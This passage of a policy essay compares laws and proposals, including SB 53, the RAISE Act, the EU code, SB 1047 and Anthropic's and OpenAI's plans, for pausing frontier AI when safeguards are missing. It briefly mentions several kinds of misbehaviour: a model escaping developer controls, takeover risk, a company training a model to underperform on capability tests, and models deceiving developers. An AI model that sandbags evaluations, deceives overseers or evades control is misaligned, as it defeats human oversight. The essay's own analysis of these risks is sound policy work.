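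A legal duty to keep safety promises gives a developer a reason to promise less. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its security will be six weeks late, and that a pause of that length would cost $600 million. If the law forces the company to keep a promise to pause, that promise has an expected cost of $120 million, which the company can avoid by making a vaguer one. Larger penalties make promises more credible but also give companies a stronger reason not to make them.

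California's penalty is probably too small to have much of either effect. In this example the pause costs $100 million a week, so the $1 million maximum fine equals the cost of less than two hours of delay. Anthropic withdrew its general pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but its stated reasons concerned competitors. Avoiding such a small fine would also have been a poor reason to change the policy.

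A developer in California can also weaken its framework after publishing it. It must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but it does not need permission. Having to justify the change publicly may embarrass a company that lowers a standard it was about to miss. The EU code sets a minimum by requiring signatories' frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art". That phrase is vague, but it gives the AI Office grounds to object if one developer's rules are much weaker than other developers'.

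The state laws improve on having no policy, because a large developer that never wrote a framework now has to publish one, and outsiders can compare it with its competitors' frameworks. The legal duty may give the least careful companies their first written rules, but also weaken the most demanding policies.

### One model under all three laws

A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion has a new model that reaches the developer's threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. Under the developer's framework, training, internal use and release must all wait until the weights are secure against criminal groups and ordinary insiders. One control is unfinished, so a single employee can still copy the weights. Fixing this will take six weeks, and the delay will cost $600 million. New York's law has taken effect, and the developer has signed the EU code.

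| | EU Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Must wait, unless the developer can justify the remaining risk as acceptable | Must wait, because the framework requires it | Same as California |
| Internal use and training | The code requires a halt on the same condition, but its legal backing before release is in dispute | Must wait, because the framework requires it | Same as California |
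| Officials' power to take the model off the market | Yes | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |
| Maximum fine | $900 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

On paper, California and New York reach further into this developer's work than the EU, because their laws require the developer to follow its own framework, which covers training. But even if a court counted each of the 42 days as a separate violation and imposed the maximum penalty for each, the total would be $42 million in California and $124 million in New York, both well below the cost of the pause. Only the EU's maximum penalty exceeds that cost, and breaking the EU rule would cost more than obeying it only if the Commission found the violation and imposed at least two thirds of the maximum.

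If the framework had instead called protection against insiders a "goal" and promised no halt, the developer could release the model immediately without violating its framework under California or New York law, as long as it was truthful about its security. In the EU, it would still have to show that the risk of theft was acceptable and its cybersecurity adequate. However, the Commission might need to evaluate the model before it could prove a breach.

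The developer could also keep the strict framework until the problem appeared and then rewrite it. In California, it would have up to 30 days to publish the new version. In the EU, the code would require it to give the AI Office the complete text and an explanation within five business days of confirming the change. It would also have to confirm the new framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, so the rewrite would save at most four of the six weeks.

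## Proposals to write the halt into law

California and New York let each developer decide in its own framework when it must stop, and the EU lets developers define acceptable risk. Several proposals would give more of that decision to a court or a government agency. The proposals differ most on how much evidence of danger they would require and on whether officials could stop training as well as release.

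### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, came closer to requiring a pause when safeguards are missing than the law that replaced it. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, security suited to the risk from sophisticated attackers, and a way to shut the model down completely.

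Before releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer could not go ahead if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

The training duties would have depended on the model's size and cost, so they would have applied before anyone knew what it could do. The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing approval, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, a first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and any later one up to 30 percent.

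Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized it for imposing strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in high-risk settings.

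The gap he describes in his first objection is real, but a size threshold also spares small companies from expensive tests, and lawmakers can lower the threshold. His second objection makes more sense for harms such as unfair lending decisions than for weapons, because a terrorist could get help from a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had deployed in a high-risk setting.

### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

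In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had until then mainly supported transparency laws because nobody had known exactly what form the risks would take, and a stricter law might have missed the most important ones. He now wanted governments to regulate frontier models like airplanes, with mandatory tests and the power to block or reverse a release.

*Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes Anthropic's own proposal, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The proposal applies only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development. They would have to secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, and hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The government could "block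 or deter" deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe through biology, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated AI research. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each developer periodically, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An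 evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington, D.C., would order the halt.

Anthropic said the bill represented its June proposals, but the reported terms are weaker. The June framework refers to a "significant" risk, which need not be imminent. It also lists automated AI research as a danger, but the draft does not include it among the causes that could justify a block. Amodei's comparison with airplanes implies a different burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer must show regulators that a new design meets safety standards before selling it. Under the draft, the government would have to show a court that a model was dangerous.

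The word "imminent" could exclude some of the worst risks. If releasing a model created a 1 percent chance, spread over ten years, of a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, but a judge might not consider the danger imminent. Officials would have trouble acting on missing security for the same reason. They can often show that thieves could steal a model's weights, but rarely that they are about to. The draft is therefore more like an emergency power than a pause that applies whenever required safeguards are missing.

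Still, a demanding test makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike by blocking its product, because they must first persuade a judge.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thinks Anthropic's draft arguably makes it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today, and worries that passing it would forestall stronger regulation. A law that adds a new power to halt models could make them harder to block if courts treated its conditions as the only grounds for a halt.

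### Amodei's November outline

Amodei went much further on November 30, in what he called an early outline of legislation. Parekh notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Those companies would have to accept embedded evaluators as well as risk assessments and outside tests.

The government could also block internal training and use, as well as release, if they presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei would require it to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions, but would still rather have the government make them than trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

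Amodei's outline also includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait would be the same however good the developer's protections were, so this is not a safeguard-conditioned pause. Lifland estimates that the speed limit would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

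In the last part of the outline, Amodei proposes two ways to slow AI. One is to limit the computing power spent on AI research. The other is to stop companies from training or deploying a model above a set capability threshold until its safety and security have improved to match. He prefers the second for its incentives, and it would write into law the rule that companies must pause when required safeguards are missing. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

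This preference fits Amodei's view that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | Unreasonable risk of critical harm from a very large model | Significant risk of catastrophe in four areas | Imminent risk above set levels of harm | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold without matching safeguards |
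| Protections | Security and shutdown controls before training; safeguards before release | Strong security, tests and published reports | The halt depends on expected harm, not on a named protection | Safety and security that match the model's capability |
| What can stop | Release and most internal use; training if its own duties are unmet | Deployment | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
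| Who decides | The developer, then a court | The government, using outside assessments | A federal judge | The government, possibly a federal center |
| Timing | Before training and before release | Regular reports and reviews | Evaluators report within 72 hours of finishing | Assessment at the start of training or internal use |
| Protection for the developer | A court hearing | Measures against favoritism and arbitrary decisions | The government must first persuade a judge | A defined administrative process |

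Outside evaluators' findings could lead to a block under all three 2026 proposals, whereas in OpenAI's voluntary program evaluators can criticize a release but not stop it.

### The case for limiting computing power instead

Westover thinks a rule based on safety arguments would stop developers too late. He compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may not work as fast as expected. Thieves could also steal a company's research methods before the company had built any model dangerous enough to trigger the rule. And rivals may not believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now has already made a sacrifice.

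Part of this criticism applies only to rules limited to deployment. Amodei's version would also cover training and require better security, so officials could intervene before a finished model existed. But Westover's point about braking distance still applies if the capability threshold is too high or tests miss the capability.

A limit on computing power requires no judgment about whether a particular model is safe. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log everything their AI chips do, sort the work by purpose, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. The government or the companies could then cap the share used to make models more capable. In the proposal's example, a developer uses 64 percent of its computing power this way. It would have to reduce that share to meet a cap of 15 percent, and could use the freed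 chips to serve customers or do safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Deciding what counts toward their cap is difficult. The cap includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, so some safety research would have to compete for the same 15 percent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests avoiding this problem by requiring developers to spend perhaps a quarter of their computing power on safety work and publish nearly all of the code and results. A company that used this share to improve its products would be paying for research that its competitors could copy.

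That plan has four options. The simplest is a pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Another would set minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and a third would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. The last would cap risk. Several outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the company would have to keep the average below the cap.

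The plan considers a well-run risk ceiling the best option because it rewards precautions and slows developers most when the danger is greatest. A fixed cap on research gains most of its extra time earlier, when that time is less valuable. But a cap treats every company alike, while a risk assessment gives officials more room to favor one company and gives companies more reason to pressure the assessors. Westover, writing for the same group, opposes relying on such assessments now, while the science behind them is immature.

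The plan's example ceiling is also very high, at roughly a 1 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. For three companies over 18 months, the total chance would be about 42 percent if the risks were independent. The group chose the figure as an estimate of what the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China. A law could use the same method with a lower ceiling, but developers might have to stop until they had much better evidence of safety.

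The two routes could work together. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) recommends preparing resource limits, safety requirements and speed limits, then combining them in sequence. He warns that officials alarmed by the pace of AI may shut down a developer or ban new models if they have no workable plan. Audited records of computing power would also make a pause tied to safeguards easier to enforce, because inspectors could check that a company had not moved a halted training run to other chips.

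### OpenAI's limit relative to people

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI within such limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes them as limits for AI companies to agree on, with safeguards required before each increase.

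This resembles Amodei's second route, but better safeguards might not be enough to lift the limit, because even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The limit could therefore rise as safety methods improved and people's capabilities grew.

Altman and Brockman also want companies to share each model's perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text. Scores on a common test could help show which developer was ahead, but a regulator would need other evidence to measure how far a model exceeded human understanding. If the companies set the limits by agreement instead of by law, they would also face the antitrust problem that affects any joint pause.

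### Outcomes or lists of controls

These details may soon matter in Congress. Johnson notes that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called AI regulation a top priority for his party's new majority.

A law can require a result, such as a low risk of theft, or specific controls, such as having two people approve any access to model weights. SB 1047 mostly required results, which would have left courts to decide what counted as reasonable care. A list of required controls is clearer but goes out of date.

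Congress could put the required result in the statute and tell an agency to publish controls that normally satisfy it. A developer that had every control would be presumed to comply until a test showed otherwise. For example, if testers copied the weights despite a two-person rule, the developer would have to fix the weakness even though it had followed the list. Companies could use the list to plan their work, but a system that failed a test would not be guaranteed approval.

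### Proof, deadlines and appeals

How certain officials should be before ordering a halt depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a six-week halt costs $600 million and would prevent the harm from releasing a model with inadequate safeguards, which averages $10 billion. The halt is worthwhile if the chance that the safeguards are inadequate exceeds 6 percent. A court that required the government to show that the safeguards were more likely than not inadequate would allow many releases that were not worth the risk. But if the expected harm were only $1 billion, the break-even chance would be 60 percent, and the same court would allow some halts that were not worth the cost.

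Congress could require developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate above thresholds for mass-casualty dangers, and leave the burden with the government for lesser harms, because no single standard of proof suits both.

The law must also specify whether a developer can proceed if an agency misses its deadline. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but companies planning a large merger can usually complete it after a waiting period unless the government intervenes. For AI, the default could depend on whether the developer can undo the release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could go ahead after the deadline, since officials could still have it withdrawn, but one that wants to publish the weights would have to wait for the agency's decision.

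The October draft appears to let release continue until a judge intervenes. An evaluator could take up to 72 hours to report a danger, and the government would then have to prepare a case. If the developer published the weights in the meantime, a court order could not retrieve them. An automatic hold starting at the report would block release while the government prepared its case.

The choice between an agency and a court also determines who must persuade a court. If an agency can order a halt, the developer has to ask a court to overturn it, and the court will usually examine whether the agency acted reasonably, without reassessing the model. If only a court can order the halt, the government must win its case before the halt takes effect. An agency can act faster and employ specialists, so it is better suited to urgent technical decisions, provided the developer gets a prompt hearing afterward.

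### Keeping thresholds current

A threshold based on computing power becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall below SB 1047's threshold and only just exceed Anthropic's. SB 1047 would have let state officials revise its definition of covered models from 2027.

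AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the limits according to measured capability. This would follow progress more closely, but a company could train its model to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking the company's research records.

Whatever measure the law uses, Congress would need to state clearly that an agency may change it. Since 2024, American courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, so a developer could challenge a stricter threshold that the statute did not clearly authorize.

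### Models developed abroad

An American law could cover every model offered to American customers, wherever the developer trained it. It could also apply to American companies overseas, so they could not avoid a halt by moving a training run abroad. It could do little about a foreign developer that published a model's weights, beyond stopping American companies from hosting the model.

The more common objection is that China would catch up. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If each new model required a wait of 60 to 90 days and all progress stopped during it, the waits for four generations of models would add up to 8 to 12 months and use up that lead. But Lifland expects a much smaller delay because researchers could continue working with older models.

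AI Futures Project adds that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less advanced models and methods to copy or steal. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and endorses three bills for this purpose, which Mowshowitz supports too. Lifland doubts that domestic measures are enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an international agreement.

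### Overriding state law

In June, Anthropic opposed any federal override of state AI laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework, and even then it wanted a narrow override. The October draft would have overridden some state rules anyway. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, identifies these as certain disclosure and incident-reporting laws and notes that federal override was already dividing Democrats. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would revise the draft after the criticism.

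By November 30, Amodei wanted any federal bill to "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz quotes him, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it already covers.

California's disclosure law also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, which can include a promise to pause when safeguards are missing. If Congress replaced that whole law with a power to block only imminent catastrophes, the promise could lose its legal force. Overriding only the duplicate reporting requirements would spare companies some paperwork and keep the promise enforceable.

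## Is a pause a compliance gap or a verdict on the technology?

A legislator can vote for a safeguard-conditioned pause without voting against AI. Supporters can describe the pause as a response to a compliance gap, meaning a shortfall that the developer can fix before carrying on. The argument runs as follows:

1. Work stops only while a dangerous model lacks its required protections.
2. The developer can supply those protections.
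3. Once it has supplied them, work may resume.
4. Someone can therefore support the halt without believing that people should not build AI.

A person might want AI development to continue and still support pausing it until developers have the required protections, even if no developer turns out to be able to supply them. In that case, the pause would work like a ban that this person never wanted. Anyone who promises that the pause will be temporary has to show that developers can supply the protections, which is much harder than showing that supporters need not oppose the technology.

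### The political appeal

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, supporters of conditional pauses argued that these could win much wider support than a blanket ban on systems above a certain size. Most people already agree that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, so they only have to settle when a system counts as dangerous. A conditional rule also doesn't make companies give up anything they already do. Because the pause comes later, safety researchers can study more capable models, and clearer evidence of danger may make people willing to pause for longer. These supporters conceded that an unconditional pause is harder to game and easier to explain, which matters if a campaign can get only about five words across to the public.

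Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's first scaling policy, made a similar case in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause and not a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and he urged them to campaign for that condition in companies' scaling policies, and then in law. He thought companies and governments would sacrifice future gains more readily than present ones, so they would accept strict rules for models that did not exist yet. People who doubt that AI will ever reach the capabilities these rules cover could accept them too, because if they are right, the rules will never restrict anything.

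Many companies adopted such policies, but promises about the distant future are easy to make. Anthropic withdrew its general commitment to pause when the expensive requirements drew near. In a 2025 review of Hubinger's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that voluntary policies were unlikely to make a company pause on its own. He thought the essay's title could be roughly right for policies enforced through international regulation. Hubinger replied that government action had been part of his plan from the start.

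In 2026, Amodei also distinguished a delay from a verdict on the technology. In a 2023 interview quoted in the comments on Hubinger's essay, he had called stopping, whether indefinitely or for a set period, an extreme position that didn't make much sense to him. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing capability growth so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November he still thought stopping AI was undesirable, but he announced the six-week delay to improve security and alignment. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. If developers can improve the odds by building carefully, a missing safeguard is a reason to wait until it is ready.

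But this position depends on a judgment about the technology. Amodei believes people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument's political appeal also has limits. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, so the public may not believe a company that announces it has closed its own safeguard gap. Some people who would welcome slower development also oppose making safeguards a legal condition. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, rather than an approval system, to discipline the industry.

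### A reactor with a missing safety system

American nuclear regulation has a shutdown rule that fits the compliance-gap argument well. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* requires a reactor's license to include "limiting conditions for operation", which set minimum performance levels for safety equipment while the plant runs. If the plant doesn't meet one of these conditions, the operator must shut down the reactor or take a remedial action that the license allows until the condition is met again. For example, an operator that loses one of two backup pumps might have a set number of hours to repair it.

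The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has a rule for problems that the listed actions don't cover. Its model wording from 1980 gave operators who could not fix such a problem 37 hours to bring the reactor to cold shutdown: one hour to reach hot standby, six more to reach hot shutdown, and another 30 to reach cold shutdown. Few people would see a shutdown for an unfixed problem as a verdict on nuclear power.

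Operators face a stricter rule if they exceed a safety limit, which protects the physical barriers that contain radioactive material. They must shut down, and they cannot restart without the NRC's formal authorization (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). An AI law could similarly let a developer resume work after repairing a faulty access control, but require a regulator's permission if its model had escaped from a test.

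The comparison with a reactor shutdown fails partly because of who decides whether the technology is acceptable. The NRC licensed the reactor before any pump broke, so a public authority had already decided that running it with working safety systems was acceptable. That is why a shutdown can be only a compliance gap. Frontier developers generally make the equivalent decision about their own models.

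The NRC also bases its conditions on a detailed safety analysis of the plant, including the accidents it must withstand. Engineers can calculate, for example, how much cooling a reactor core needs. AI has no comparable analysis, which is why Westover distrusts safety cases for highly capable models. Without such an analysis, an AI developer could have every protection on its list and still lack an important one.

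A repaired reactor goes back to doing what it did before, but an AI developer usually resumes work after a pause to build a more capable system. Resuming for that purpose is more like asking to build a new type of reactor than restarting an old one.

Shutting down a reactor or pausing a model doesn't remove all the danger. The reactor still needs cooling because radioactive decay keeps producing heat, and the developer must still guard the model's weights. The heat fades, but the weights stay dangerous for as long as thieves could use them to cause harm they otherwise couldn't.

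### Protections that nobody knows how to build

California's nuclear rule has worked out very differently. In 1976 the state barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. Daily Journal's *Is California ready to revisit nuclear?* (2026) reports that this condition has never been met. A company that wanted to build a plant could not meet it alone, because the federal government had to approve the technology.

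Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) calls California's nuclear law a ban, while Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) praises it for finally putting things in the right order. Both descriptions can be right, since the first concerns the law's effect and the second its reason. *Preemption*, an article in the Natural Resources Journal, explains that the US Supreme Court upheld the law, accepting that California could legitimately avoid the economic uncertainty of unsolved waste disposal.

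California is now reconsidering its halt on new nuclear plants because of rising energy demand, climate goals and an oil shock. The waste problem that led to the halt remains unsolved, so if lawmakers lift it, it will be because they have changed their minds about the benefits of nuclear power.

A rule for AI could end up the same way if it requires a scientific discovery. Hubinger thought researchers could reliably test what a model was able to do, but not whether it would try to do harm. For models that might be able to take control from people, he wanted policies to leave an "explicitly empty hole" where the safety test should go. Developers could not build more capable models until they understood their models well enough to fill that hole. He saw this as an advantage because it would push companies to move resources from scaling models to understanding them.

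If such a discovery had a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the pause would last ten years on average, with a 35 percent chance of lasting longer than that. Both figures assume the discovery is possible. The highest level of weight security differs because planners can at least estimate a date for it.

### A standard that rises with each model

A series of short pauses can also add up to a long one. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) described a pause that would end once it was clear how to advance somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would resume before the risk became larger. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or alternating between pauses and small advances.

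A hypothetical developer needs six months to build each new model. The protections take 12 months for the first model and six months longer for each model than for the one before. The developer starts work on each model and its protections together, and starts the next model only when both are finished. After building each model, it pauses until the protections are ready, so its pauses last 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. Every pause ends as promised, but four models take seven years instead of two, and the developer spends five of those years paused.

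Some supporters want this effect. Paul Christiano, who founded the research center that then included ARC Evals, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that governments sharing his view of the risk should already have policies that would often cause temporary pauses or slowdowns. His example was requiring better security or risk assessment before larger training runs, and he expected some of these measures to take a fairly long time. Supporters who expect pauses to last that long should say so, because "temporary" will give most people the wrong idea.

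### Dangers outside the requirements

A developer can also meet every requirement while a serious danger remains. No rule on weapons covered GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty. Amodei's September essay lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks, and people who lose their jobs will not be helped by classifiers or secure servers.

One commenter on Hubinger's essay objected that passing tests for every problem anyone has thought of isn't enough, and that developers would also need strong evidence that they hadn't missed a catastrophic one. Hubinger agreed, which was why he wanted tests of how well developers understood their models.

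A pause can end on schedule while reasons for caution remain. Leicht distinguishes safety rules from efforts to slow AI down. One person might want slower progress so that defenders and institutions can keep up, even if each model meets its safety standard. Another might insist on the standard but not object to fast progress. Closing a safeguard gap addresses only the second person's concern.

### A developer that will not pay

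Some developers could build the required protections but would find them too expensive. The compliance-gap argument seems to fit this case best, because the pause lasts only as long as the developer refuses to pay. Whether the requirement is reasonable depends on what it prevents.

A developer might shelve a model worth $15 billion to itself and its customers because the required protections would cost $20 billion. If releasing the model unprotected would cause $50 billion of harm on average, shelving it is the right outcome. If the average harm would be only $2 billion, the rule has cost society $13 billion. A developer that says it "cannot" comply may mean that compliance is technically impossible, would take too long, or would let competitors get ahead. Lawmakers should find out which, because technical impossibility is the only one of these obstacles that no amount of money could remove.

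### The judgment inside "compliance"

Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge whether a developer complies. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) works through an optimistic scenario in which a developer tries to reduce the risk that its AI causes an existential catastrophe. To get the risk down to 0.25 percent, the developer would still need evidence that is 13 times as likely to appear if the AI is safe as it is if the AI is unsafe, which implies a risk of about 3 percent before that evidence.

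This developer already complies with a limit of 5 percent. If the limit were 0.25 percent, the same developer, with the same model, protections and test results, would have to stop until it found evidence that Greenblatt thinks would be quite difficult to get. Engineers can use their expertise to estimate the risk, but not to determine which limit society should accept.

A list of required controls makes it harder to see that someone chose how much risk to accept. A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights sets no numerical risk limit, but whoever wrote it decided to tolerate the risk of two employees conspiring and not the risk of one acting alone.

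Much of the argument over Amodei's position is about whether a pause reflects a compliance gap or a verdict on the technology. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks of future AI acceptable. Lifland doubts that researchers are just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Both objections would still apply if Anthropic finished its classifiers in January.

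### The case for stopping now

People who want an unconditional pause object that the conditional rule presumes development should continue. One commenter on Hubinger's essay argued that such policies treat further scaling as safe until a test shows otherwise, and that they assume a substantial period in which models trigger the tests but cannot yet cause human extinction. Another participant replied that a substantial risk from the next generation of models would be very surprising. The commenter shared that intuition but did not trust it enough to put the risk of extinction below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power, and noted that a 1 percent risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

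That generation of models did not cause a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that the risk was any lower, since a catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening is avoided 99 times out of 100.

The presumption that development should continue comes from where the threshold is set, and lawmakers could reverse it by putting the threshold below today's models and requiring proof of safety before anyone went further. Hubinger thought that even a full stop would probably take this form, with thresholds "essentially impossible to meet". The commenter also wanted a conditional stop, a moratorium until there were internationally acceptable scaling policies. The two disagreed mainly about what companies may do before the conditions are settled. Stopping early avoids the risk of noticing danger too late, but it also keeps researchers from studying more capable models, which might help them learn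 how to make AI safe.

Critics also complain that AI has already passed earlier warning signs without a halt. Some propose "retroactive if-then commitments", under which companies would act as if they had set their conditions for pausing several years ago. In 2020, for example, people might have agreed to pause if AI systems seemed to deceive their developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close. Under the proposal, companies would pause until safety researchers agreed on the right protections and those protections were fully in place.

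Such conditions are easy to choose with hindsight. Someone in 2020 might also have promised to stop once an AI could pass a bar exam, which would have been a poor sign of danger. Safety researchers disagree so much that waiting for them to agree could make the pause indefinite. Companies have also acted on some warning signs, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra.

The proposal is still a useful check, because people get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them. Critics can also point to real commitments, such as the entry-level researcher threshold that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. A developer that drops a threshold should explain what it has learned that shows the ability is less dangerous than it once thought.

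### The fear of a ban by another name

Opponents of pausing worry instead that a temporary halt will become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid AI progress depends on the momentum of investment. Because investors are easily frightened, a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding for the field. By the time the protections were ready, nobody might be willing to fund the next model. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Westover, who wants to slow AI down, also warns that a rule based on safety arguments might pause it for too long, delaying its benefits or letting an adversary build powerful AI first.

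This worry is much stronger for a halt of several years than for one of six weeks. Lawmakers can reduce it by choosing requirements that some developer could plausibly meet, publishing an estimate of how long that will take, and reviewing the requirements on fixed dates. If a review finds that nobody can meet them, the legislature should vote on whether to keep the halt, so that it doesn't continue by default because of an old condition, as has happened in California for 50 years.

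If a model is dangerous and no adequate protection exists, opponents of a pause have to argue that the benefits of going ahead without that protection are worth the risk, not just object that the pause amounts to a ban.
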